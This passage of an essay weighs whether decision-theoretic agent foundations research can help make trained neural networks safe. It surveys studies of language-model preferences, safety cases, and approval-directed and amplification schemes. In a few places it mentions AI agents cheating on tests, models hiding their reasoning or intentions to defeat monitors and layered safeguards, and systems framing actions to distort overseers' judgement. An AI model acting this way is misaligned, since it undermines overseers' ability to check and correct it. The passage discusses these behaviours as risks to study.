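The clearest resemblance so far is in prediction. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes an experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on symbols from a simple random machine. The machine moves between three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each state and update all three by Bayes' rule. Suppose the states start out equally likely, and a symbol has a probability of 0.8 in one state and 0.1 in each of the others. An observer who sees that symbol should assign a probability of 0.8 to the first state, and must then allow for the machine changing state.

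Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. For this machine, the points an ideal observer can reach form an intricate fractal. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity and looked for fixed weighted sums of it that would give the observer's probabilities. They found some, and plotting them reproduced the fractal. They had trained the network only to predict the next symbol, without programming Bayes' rule into it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how the network's attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, builds this pattern.

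This is good evidence that training can produce something close to ideal inference without a designer who understands it. It supports Kosoy's hope that a simple theory can describe a messy network, at least in part. But the researchers already knew the three hidden states, and nobody has a comparable list for the process that produces human writing. The network also had no decisions to make. Its training directly rewarded accurate prediction, so tracking the right probabilities helped at every step.

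### Preferences that look coherent

The best-known evidence about choice comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them pick one. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and some random variation σ²(x):

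P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ uses the normal distribution to turn the gap between two utilities into a probability. For example, if the utilities of x and y average 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Preferences are more coherent when such utilities predict the choices better.

Larger models fitted better. Choosing at random would produce a cycle like the one with the drinks in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but for the largest models the probability of a cycle was below 1%. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results, as expected utility requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time.

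One of the findings is that GPT-4o departed from the ideal by discounting future money along a hyperbolic curve, as people tend to. Larger models fitted that curve better. Suppose an agent divides the value of any sum by 1 plus the number of months it must wait. It prefers $100 now to $150 in a month, which is worth only $75 to it. But it prefers $150 in 13 months to $100 in 12, since these are worth about $10.70 and $7.70. An ideal agent with fixed goals would not later reverse that preference, but this agent will prefer the $100 a year later if it keeps using the same curve.

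Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, objected that fitting utilities to a fixed list is too easy a test. They took outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative. After checks, they kept 100 of these sets and compared every version with 30 other statements. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of the seven versions over one statement. A curve passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

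| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model did better with time to reason, but the largest did not do best. This counts against the idea that coherence simply grows with capability, though three models from one family are too few to settle the question. The test is also strict in that a single small dip makes a curve fail, but lenient in that a model passes if it rejects all seven versions every time.

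Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether random noise around one ranking could explain the inconsistencies. If it could, a model that usually chose A over B and B over C should choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. In nearly all cases, seven open-weight models broke this rule too often for noise to be a plausible explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

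The researchers' explanation is that a model mixes several rankings, each consistent. Suppose it uses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. It will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, although no single ranking contains a cycle. Mixtures often predicted the choices better. On the moral dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, with 2.57 for people. The highest estimates are doubtful because the method became less reliable in the researchers' own checks when the true number was five. Several models also seemed to need more than one ranking for the populations of American cities, where there is a right answer, so some of the apparent rankings may reflect gaps in knowledge more than multiple values.

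These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can avoid cycles and still break the stricter rule. For example, it might choose A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C only 60% of the time. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, similarly found that no single utility function reproduced models' estimates of what a person would pay for things, though those estimates concern someone else's preferences rather than the model's own.

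Even when a model's choices are consistent, the preferences they imply may not affect how it acts. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that utilities fitted to the choices of seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat those for a low-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the model to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve.

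The models wrote worse when the prize would go to a harmful cause, so the offer affected them, although they may not have believed in the sponsor. An ideal agent acts to bring about what it prefers, and on this evidence a consistent ranking of outcomes does not show that a model is such an agent. The experiment covered the quality of short pieces of writing, and a long task with real tools might give a different result.

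### Newcomb's problem as a test

Decision theory is harder to test because people disagree about the right answers. In Newcomb's problem, an agent sees $1,000 in a transparent box next to a closed one, and may take both boxes or only the closed one. The closed box already contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses this problem to show how causal and evidential agents choose differently.

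If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an evidential agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 from the closed box alone and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 from both. It takes only the closed box, as it would with any predictor right more than 50.05% of the time. A causal agent takes both, because its choice cannot change what is already in the box.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Radford M., 2026) notes that 57 years of debate over Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus, and defends the causal answer. It argues that only a predictor that accurately simulates the agent's thoughts could be nearly perfect, and that in that case causal theory itself recommends taking one box. Because the debate is unsettled, a researcher who scores a model's answer as right or wrong is taking a side in it.

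In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues dealt with this by separating questions that have an agreed answer from questions that reveal an attitude. They found that more capable models tended to favour evidential answers. The models were answering puzzles that philosophers have discussed at length in print, and this tendency may not carry over to how they act.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures how similar two models are by how often they give the same answer to such questions. Two models answering at random would agree about 34.1% of the time. The paper reports that signals of similarity can induce cooperation. An evidential or functional agent would cooperate with a close enough copy of itself. But a model could also cooperate because people in its training text are kinder to those who resemble them, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone how the model reasoned.

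When the other player isn't a copy of the model, models mostly give the textbook answer, which is to defect. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), six of eight models immediately chose to defect in an ordinary one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Meta AI switched to defection after correcting its analysis, and Mistral declined to choose. Their answers also included the standard caveat that trust, reputation or repeated play would change the analysis.

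Designers can build an agent to follow a theory rather than wait for training to produce one that resembles it. Work on infra-Bayesian agents takes this approach and reports that they outperform standard reinforcement learners in the worst case. The theory describes such agents because they were designed to follow it, but developers don't make language models this way.

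## Whether such a theory would apply to trained neural networks

Developers do not design language models to follow a theory of reasoning and choice. Even if researchers produced a good theory, they would still need a way to use it to make a trained network safer.

### Four ways a theory could help

Rice and Manheim found four different accounts of how HRAD would help, and found that its supporters were often unclear about which one they meant.

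| Route | What the research would provide | Who has defended it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental usefulness | Some insight into safety, with no claim that HRAD matters more than other work | Wei Dai |
| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about agents, with or without an exact theory | Yudkowsky, Soares, Demski and Rob Bensinger, all of MIRI |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build one safe agent from the ground up | Demski, who expects it to be possible |
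| Prediction | A theory exact enough to say roughly what any agent will do | John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher |

Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, argued only that studying decisions helps people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures. This claim is easy to defend, but it isn't a reason to prioritize HRAD over other safety research. The other three routes come with the much stronger claim that people cannot align smarter-than-human systems without this research.

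MIRI's researchers have mostly defended deconfusion. Demski, for example, wrote in 2018 that AI safety seemed fairly hopeless to him while he was still so confused about rationality and decisions. Yudkowsky expected any technique used in a real safe AI to have a very simple core, which might take three paragraphs to explain. Demski has also said that people will one day be able to build agents from the ground up, though he hasn't necessarily said that his own research aims at this.

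Rice and Manheim use logic to separate precise specification from prediction. Let P(x) mean "we can understand and predict how the AI system x will act in a satisfying way". The two routes then promise theories that make different statements true:

Precise specification: ∃x P(x), or "there exists a system x for which P(x) is true"

Prediction: ∀x P(x), or "for all systems x, P(x) is true"

The first is something like designing one bridge and showing that it will stand. The second is more like being able to judge any bridge, including those without drawings.

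Prediction would be more useful for trained networks, since a theory that covers one specially designed agent doesn't apply to a network that somebody else has already trained. Precise specification helps only if developers adopt the safe design, which they are unlikely to do if it works much worse than competing designs. But Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, although some critics, perhaps including Dewey, seemed to think this was MIRI's goal.

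Wentworth hopes for a theory that would let people predict an agent without following every number in its network. He compares it to statistical mechanics, which explains heat and pressure through the average behaviour of particles. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Nobody can in practice calculate its pressure by following all of them, but a physicist can calculate it from the air's density and temperature. Wentworth hopes to find similar shortcuts for agents.

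### Top-level and subsystem reasoning

Jessica Taylor, the MIRI researcher who wrote up the case for HRAD in early 2017, distinguished between top-level and subsystem reasoning in a system. The designers understand how top-level reasoning works, for instance because they wrote the algorithm. Top-level reasoning can produce subsystem reasoning, which by default the designers do not understand as an algorithm.

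AlphaGo has both top-level and subsystem reasoning. Its designers wrote the search through possible lines of play, the procedure for learning from games against itself and the rule for adjusting the network, so these are top-level. Whatever the network does to propose a move in a given position is subsystem reasoning. It may well involve predicting what the move would lead to, but nobody programmed the network to do that.

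Taylor thought that the top-level algorithms explained most of AlphaGo's performance. DeepMind's figures for AlphaGo Zero, a successor from 2017, support her. With the search, the program had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which chess and Go players use to compare strength. The network alone had a rating of 3,055. A player who is d points weaker can expect to win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

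of the games, which for a gap of 2,130 points is about one game in 211,000. Still, the network without any search was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

Taylor then stated what she took to be MIRI's main concern, as an argument in five steps. In it, "pivotal" acts are those that decisively affect how the arrival of advanced AI turns out.

1. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts will be good at choosing actions by their consequences.
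2. The usual way of developing AI will not produce this ability in top-level reasoning.
3. The first such systems will therefore have the ability in their subsystems.
4. Subsystem reasoning of this kind will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will not match human interests.
5. The usual way of developing AI will therefore produce systems with the wrong goals, and they will cause a catastrophe.

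Steps 2 and 3 have held up well. Developers of language models write the training procedure and leave the network to learn how to plan. A 2024 study also gives direct evidence that networks learn to consider consequences. Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without its search. In positions where the network favored a single line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92% accuracy. The network had learned to look ahead even though the program already had a separate search for that purpose.

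Step 4 is too strong for the systems that exist so far. When OpenAI's agents cheated on their test in 2026, the company traced the behaviour to training that had rewarded cheating. The models that became misaligned after training on bad advice seem to have imitated characters from their training text. These bad goals were not random. Taylor also pointed out that a system with well-understood top-level reasoning would still need the right objective, which HRAD does not supply.

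Soares thought people could build a highly capable system without understanding good reasoning, and said he would have been less worried if they could not. He hoped that people who did understand good reasoning could design systems that reason in transparent parts instead of opaque ones. One commenter doubted that such a design would last. They expected learned subsystems to become smarter than the top level through rapid trial and improvement, and to consist of many tricks with no short, complete description.

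If developers keep building opaque systems, researchers can still use a theory to decide what to look for inside them. Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves in a chess-playing network because they knew that good chess players think ahead. A better account of how agents should handle logical uncertainty might similarly suggest what to look for in a language model. But looking ahead is a far older and simpler idea than anything in HRAD, so the chess study is stronger evidence that concepts are useful than that a complete theory would be.

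### Dewey's doubts about application

Dewey looked for cases where someone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem, or to design the system to avoid it, and found none. By such a description he meant a set of axioms that fully describe some aspect of reasoning, and that researchers choose because the axioms or their consequences are desirable in themselves. AIXI and Solomonoff induction come close to what HRAD aims for, but they did not seem to have been useful for real systems. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI inspired their work, which he thought was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed.

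He acknowledged that too few people might have tried, and said that successful attempts would be most likely to change his mind. The best candidate since then is an experiment by Shai and colleagues, who found an ideal observer's probabilities inside a small transformer. They used a theory of ideal inference to explain what the network had learned, but not to fix a fault in the network.

Dewey's next doubt was that an efficient, practical system can only approximate an ideal reasoner, and the approximation may lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, shows how this can happen. The program keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action in each situation. After each step, it moves the relevant entry towards the reward it received plus the highest entry for the next situation. The table provably converges to the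 right values if the program keeps trying every action in every situation and gradually shrinks its corrections.

Most real problems have too many situations for a table, so engineers use a formula or a network to estimate the values, and then the proof no longer applies. Suppose situation A always leads to situation B and no reward ever arrives, so that both are worth 0. A crude formula estimates A at w and B at 2w, where w is a number the program can adjust. The program counts future reward at 99% of its value and corrects a tenth of the error at each step. If it updates only when it visits A, then

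w ← w + 0.1 × (0.99 × 2w − w) = 1.098w

Each update raises the estimate for A towards the estimate for B, but it also raises the estimate for B, so the estimate for A never catches up. After 100 updates, w is more than 11,000 times its starting value. With a table, the estimate for A would have settled just below the estimate for B.

The same history also offers some support for HRAD. In 2015 DeepMind published a version of Q-learning with a deep neural network that learned to play dozens of Atari video games, many of them about as well as a professional games tester. It had no guarantee of convergence, but its designers knew from the theory which quantity to estimate. Kosoy cites Q-learning and this deep version to illustrate one of her plans for alignment, in which researchers would first prove that an impractical algorithm is aligned, then use experiments and informal arguments to show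 that a practical relative is about as well aligned. She would prefer a proof for the practical algorithm itself. Her example shows that a practical relative can perform well, but developers would also have to check that it was still aligned.

Dewey also worried that the theory's concepts might not match trained networks. If a network learns to predict its inputs, somebody might be able to describe it as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, but that description might not help anyone understand how the network works or fails. Similarly, a mechanic who wants to know why an engine stalls needs to know about fuel pumps, even though a single principle can describe the car's motion.

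He tentatively put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at about 25%. Much of that 25% came from the possibility that advanced systems would look very different from the machine learning of 2017. The most capable systems of 2026 are still trained neural networks, which on his reasoning should lower the estimate.

### How many steps an inexact theory can support

Rohin Shah objects that the research is several steps removed from the AI system it is meant to make safe, a problem Rice and Manheim discuss as "levels of indirection". HRAD researchers want to understand agents in general, use that to understand machine learning, and then use that to make an advanced AI system safe. Each step depends on the one before it. If each transfer of understanding succeeds 70% of the time, two in a row succeed 49% of the time and four succeed 24% of the time.

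Rice and Manheim define a precise theory as one that can support work two or more levels away, and an imprecise theory as one that can support work at most one level away. In their example, economists spent decades trying to derive inflation and recessions from the choices of individual people. To the extent that they succeeded, their theory was precise, because it let them reason from preferences to markets and from markets to whole economies.

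Shah expects MIRI's theories always to be imprecise, but he does not think imprecise ideas are useless. For example, he thinks it important that researchers have cleared up the confusion of people who say a dangerous AI would be no problem because somebody could just unplug it. That confusion is about the AI system itself, so it is only one level away. He is also more optimistic about Kosoy's plans, because they are about the system that people will eventually build.

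A commenter on an earlier version of Rice's analysis disagreed with the definition. Every simplification loses some accuracy, and on this view precise theories are valuable because people can work out how much. For example, Newton's formula for momentum is slightly wrong at any speed v. Compared with the speed of light c, its relative error is about

v² / 2c²

For a satellite moving at 7.9 kilometres per second, this is about 3.5 parts in 10 billion, so an engineer can safely ignore it. Nobody has a comparable formula for how far a language model departs from a logical inductor, or for the consequences of that difference. Shah's worry is better put this way because it then doesn't depend on counting levels, and the same point explains Dewey's worry. An approximation to an ideal reasoner is much less dangerous if its designers can calculate how far it may go wrong.

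### Bayes in machine learning and temporal logic at Amazon

Soares told Dewey that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, such as complexity penalties and tree search. Soares thought the usefulness of Bayesian justifications in machine learning was a better guide to what HRAD could offer.

A common trick in machine learning shows what he meant. Engineers often add a penalty for large weights, the adjustable numbers in a network, because it helps the network cope with new data. Suppose that n measurements with an average of 2 bear on a single weight w. With a penalty of strength λ, training minimises

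n(w − 2)²/2 + λw²/2

Bayes' rule explains where the penalty comes from. If each measurement has a variance of 1, and before seeing the data the engineer thinks w follows a normal distribution around 0 with variance 1/λ, then the most probable value of w is the one that minimises this sum. That value is 2n / (n + λ). With λ = 1, one measurement gives w = 1, and 100 measurements give w = 1.98. The engineer can see what the penalty assumes and why it should matter less as the data accumulate.

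Soares expected a good formal model of reasoning under logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks abstract theory never helps with neural networks, but it doesn't fully answer Dewey. Bayes' rule doesn't completely describe an agent, and engineers found it useful without having such a description. The penalty also makes networks predict better, which is different from giving them the right goals.

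In another reply, a commenter on Dewey's write-up suggested temporal logic as a precedent. Requirements written in temporal logic leave out a program's speed, its memory use and what its users see, but they still help engineers get one difficult part right. HRAD might likewise yield a list of requirements for part of an AI system.

Amazon's experience is good evidence that this can work in industry. Starting in 2011, its engineers described the designs of its cloud services in TLA+, a language that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport based on temporal logic. Chris Newcombe and colleagues published the results in 2015. In DynamoDB, a large database service, an automatic checker found a fault that could have lost data. The engineers had missed the fault in design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing, and the shortest sequence of events that led to it had 35 steps.

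The engineers missed a fault in a different component because they had not asked the tool to check that the program would eventually make progress. They also knew of no practical way to model the unexpected slowdowns that feedback can cause in very large systems.

The checker worked because the engineers could write down every step of their design, which nobody can do for the reasoning inside a trained network. The comparison is therefore a better argument for building an agent from understood parts, or surrounding a network with them, than for predicting the network itself.

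### What nobody can prove about every system

Some recent results in mathematics bear directly on the "for all" in the prediction route. They build on an old argument that no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would ever do harm. If such a checker existed, an opponent could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, does harm if the answer is "safe", and stops if the answer is "harmful". Either answer would then be wrong.

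Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, surveys newer work that applies such ideas to alignment. Agarwal showed in 2026 that no method can always decide whether a system able to run any program has a given non-trivial alignment property. For simpler networks such a method exists, but the problem is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. A network of 100 on/off units has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible patterns. Agarwal also showed that no finite number of tests can generally certify such a property when the possible inputs are unlimited. Yao had found similar difficulties in 2025 for strict safety requirements.

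These results rule out a perfect checker for arbitrary systems. Kosoy had already argued that the prediction route was too ambitious unless the agent's design met some constraints. But the results do not rule out a safe agent designed to be checkable, and Großmann accepts that they concern the worst case. They also do not rule out the rough predictions Wentworth hopes for. Some arrangements of gas molecules would send them all into one corner of a room, but engineers still rely on statistical mechanics because gases do not behave like that in practice. The analogy would fail for an AI system that was trying to look safe, because such a system might make itself one of the exceptions.

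Großmann adds that a guarantee about one agent may not extend to a group. Shen and colleagues (2026) compared single AI systems with organisations of several, using models trained to follow the same ethical principles. The organisations were better at reaching business goals but behaved less ethically. HRAD's work on agents that reason about copies of themselves addresses a small part of this problem, but its main theories describe a single agent.

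### Systems that are meant to be safe by design

Some researchers are trying to design the kind of system that "there exists" refers to. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without pursuing goals. It would use Bayesian inference to weigh explanations and would report its uncertainty. Researchers could use it to speed up science, including AI safety research, or as a guardrail that checks other AI agents' proposed actions.

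Of the recent proposals, this one depends most on a theory of reasoning, because it needs an account of good inference that a trained system can follow closely enough. But it avoids much of HRAD's agenda, because a system that does not act has little use for a theory of its own decisions, although the people or agents it advises still have to decide what to do. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) also criticizes its use as a guardrail, and proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient outside filter can catch everything harmful.

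Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier. Before a system acts, the verifier has to show that, according to the model, the chance of breaking the specification is small enough. The system's own reasoning can remain opaque, because the verifier checks only the system's proposed actions. This programme therefore needs a theory of the system's surroundings more than a theory of reasoning.

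Großmann points out that the guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model, which would have to be very accurate in an open and changing world. His example is an AI system that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction. The work may be harmless given current knowledge but become dangerous if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar interaction. Part of this difficulty is the problem of embedded world-models, for which HRAD researchers have no practical solution.

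### Safety cases

AI developers have turned to a less mathematical tool, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of such arguments for AI. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was "probably infeasible", but wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

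After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

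According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that developers clean up their training data, penalise models for exploiting tests, and keep automatic graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its reasoning. The guidelines also say developers should attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. A live monitor should alert a person and automatically pause a run before it does harm. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was not sure these measures would be enough, but thought that implementing them fully would be far better than current practice.

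OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several safety measures, none of which requires a theory of ideal reasoning. It says that the company has introduced safety cases, and that during research it relies heavily on security and sandboxing because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The company uses four layers of protection, so that if one fails the others may still limit the damage.

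The argument for using several layers of protection depends on whether they fail independently. If each of four layers fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. But if a single cause defeats all of them 1% of the time, the total risk is about 1%, a hundred times as high. A model that was good at finding security holes and hiding its intentions could be such a cause. To argue convincingly that the layers are independent, developers need to understand what the model can do and why it behaves as it does. A theory of agents could help with this part of a safety case, for instance by showing when a system would have a reason to deceive its monitors.

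OpenAI has since gone further. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the model. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

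They would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the next two words probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the geometric mean is 1/8 and the perplexity is its inverse, 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Prediction is the part of reasoning that existing theory describes best, but perplexity does not measure what a system will choose to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly conceded that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

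A safety case for a trained network also has to explain why good behaviour in tests will continue in untested situations. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes AI as an intellect "we don't fully understand". According to 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！*, he said that nobody has a satisfying theory of how intelligence generalises what it has learned to new situations. HRAD would not necessarily fill this gap, because a theory of how an ideal agent should reason does not predict which of the many behaviours that fit the training data a particular network will learn. Pachocki also thought people were unlikely to develop a theory of generalisation soon without help from stronger AI. Soares and Fallenstein had not wanted to depend on such help for basic theory.

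## Learning to reason from people as a rival safeguard

In 2017, Dewey preferred an alternative he called "learning to reason from humans", in which a system would learn directly to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Most developers, by contrast, train a system only on its results. The approach did not need a theory of good reasoning, because people would supply the examples. Dewey was about 75% confident that research of this kind was more promising than HRAD.

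Suppose a system manages a company's cash. If developers train it only on profits, it may find any method that raises them. Dewey's approach instead trains it by having it set out its reasoning (which bills are due, how much to keep in reserve, whether a transfer looks odd) and having people judge each step. Dewey argued that a very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorse. The system also wouldn't look for extreme solutions unless people approved of the search. And it would learn the rules of thumb and sanity checks that people use when they don't know which theory is correct.

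Dewey also wanted systems to be cautious and check with people when they are in an unfamiliar situation, doubt that people would approve, can't predict the consequences, or are considering something that could do serious harm. If asking costs 1 and a wrong payment costs 1,000, the system should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 1,000. But this rule works only if the system's estimates are about right. A system that puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 20 will go ahead and lose 50 on average. One remedy Christiano mentioned is requiring a unanimous vote among several separately trained models before the system acts.

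### Choosing what an overseer would approve

Christiano's version of the idea is a rule for choosing an action:

a* = arg max{a} V(a)

V(a) is the rating that a human overseer would give action a after thinking it over. An approval-directed system picks the action the overseer would rate highest, whereas a goal-directed system picks the action it expects to have the best consequences, even if nobody else can see why.

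The overseer has to choose the ratings carefully. Suppose the system thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the system crosses. If the overseer rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour has 0.995, so the system takes the detour.

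In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that designers who use this rule don't have to settle on a decision theory, a prior or an account of how the agent is embedded in the world. If the system's provisional decision theory recommends something plainly repugnant, the overseer will rate that action badly and the system won't take it. Similarly, a system that expects the user to approve of it shutting down will shut down. The overseer also doesn't need to know more than the system does. To judge a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it given the system's evidence.

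Dewey thought learning to reason from people would cope better with unforeseen problems than HRAD, mainly because an overseer can reject a foolish plan without knowing which theoretical error produced it. HRAD relies on researchers to notice every critical problem of reasoning and solve it formally before anyone builds the system. However, an overseer protects only against errors whose results look wrong to people.

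Christiano himself worried that a system seeking high ratings has a reason to propose actions whose descriptions distort the overseer's judgement. He also worried that the overseer may have only a week or so to think, even with help from other AI systems. Finally, he worried that outsiders might try to influence the system's predictions by running simulated copies of it, a danger similar to that posed by hostile hypotheses in Solomonoff induction.

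### A chain of assistants

A commenter on Dewey's write-up objected that a system that depends on human approval can't go far beyond human ability. Christiano replied that a person can spend an hour on a task and train an AI system to do it in milliseconds. That system can then spend an hour on a harder task and train its successor to do it in milliseconds. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* explains his plan with the example of a personal assistant:

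1. A person trains a first system to do an assistant's work as that person would, for instance by imitation.
2. The system is no wiser than its trainer, but it is faster and can run as many copies. The person has one copy schedule meetings, another order lunch and a third balance the budget, then combines their work. This is amplification.
3. A second system learns to produce quickly what the person and the copies produced slowly. This is distillation.
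4. The person works with copies of the second system to train a third, and so on.

AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way. Its search improved on the network's first guess at a move, and the network then learned to predict the result of the search. Christiano's plan replaces the search with a person who decides how to divide up the work.

One reader calculated that if the person uses two copies in each round and the starting system is useless, the system after n rounds imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. That is 7 people after three rounds and about a million after twenty. But every round has to preserve alignment. If each round has a 99% chance of doing so, the chance that all twenty succeed is 82%, and if each has a 95% chance, it falls to 36%. The plan also assumes that some people can solve arbitrarily hard problems if they can delegate enough.

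Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tried the method on five toy problems in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In one, the system had to work out where an item would end up after the same shuffle of 64 items was repeated up to 64 times. This problem divides easily, because 64 shuffles are 32 shuffles followed by 32 more. The system learned almost as quickly as one given the right answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a problem, while the system given the right answers needed tens of millions of them.

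The experiment showed that the chain can be stable even when nobody supplies the answers. But a hand-written algorithm replaced the person, so the experiment did not test whether people can divide up messy real problems. Christiano and Amodei wrote that they had explored the method only "in a preliminary way".

### Dai's objections and Christiano's replies

Wei Dai suspected that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that it had received less than a tenth as much online discussion. Several people had looked at it without writing down their objections, and each might have found a different problem and thought it not so bad, unaware of what the others had found. Dai also noticed that in 2016 Christiano had added notes to an old post saying that other parts of the plan now seemed harder than the problem the post discussed.

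Christiano agreed with the basic point, but answered that his proposal was much easier to criticise because it was concrete enough to write as code. He also thought that MIRI would eventually face most of the same difficulties. Solomonoff induction and logical inductors can be unreliable in much the same way as learned models. MIRI also has to break thinking into small steps, which must be simpler than Christiano's because a computer has to carry them out without human judgement. He concluded that researchers should work on the shared difficulties before decision theory or self-reference.

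Dai didn't accept that solving MIRI's problem would solve Christiano's. A theory of how an agent with clear values should reason might not help a group of short-lived people who don't know their own values and have to divide up an arbitrary task. The logic seems right to me, but it doesn't weaken Christiano's point about reliability, which both programmes need.

Dai's second objection was that if an overseer forbids a powerful but dangerous technique, a competitor without that overseer can still use it. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol baffled top players, who understood only later that it was brilliant. An overseer rating moves one at a time would probably have rated it poorly. Christiano later described the same dilemma with an AI system that justifies its design for a particle accelerator with an argument no physicist can follow. People can either approve the design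 without understanding the argument or give up whatever the design might have achieved.

Dai hoped that HRAD could draw developers away from opaque designs by giving them a better alternative. Another commenter thought both programmes were very unlikely to do this, and expected safe systems to perform much worse than unsafe ones under either approach.

The same commenter suggested that human reasoning may be fairly safe only because people have little computing power. In that case, a chain that imitates a million people could amplify faults that do little damage in one person. The commenter didn't think this objection was decisive, since modestly capable systems that had learned from people could help researchers solve the harder problems before anyone built more capable systems.

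According to Christiano, he gave his approach roughly even odds of working, while MIRI thought it obviously wouldn't. In a critique MIRI later published, Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's answer to each difficulty seemed to make another worse, so that no single version of the plan worked as a whole.

### What developers built

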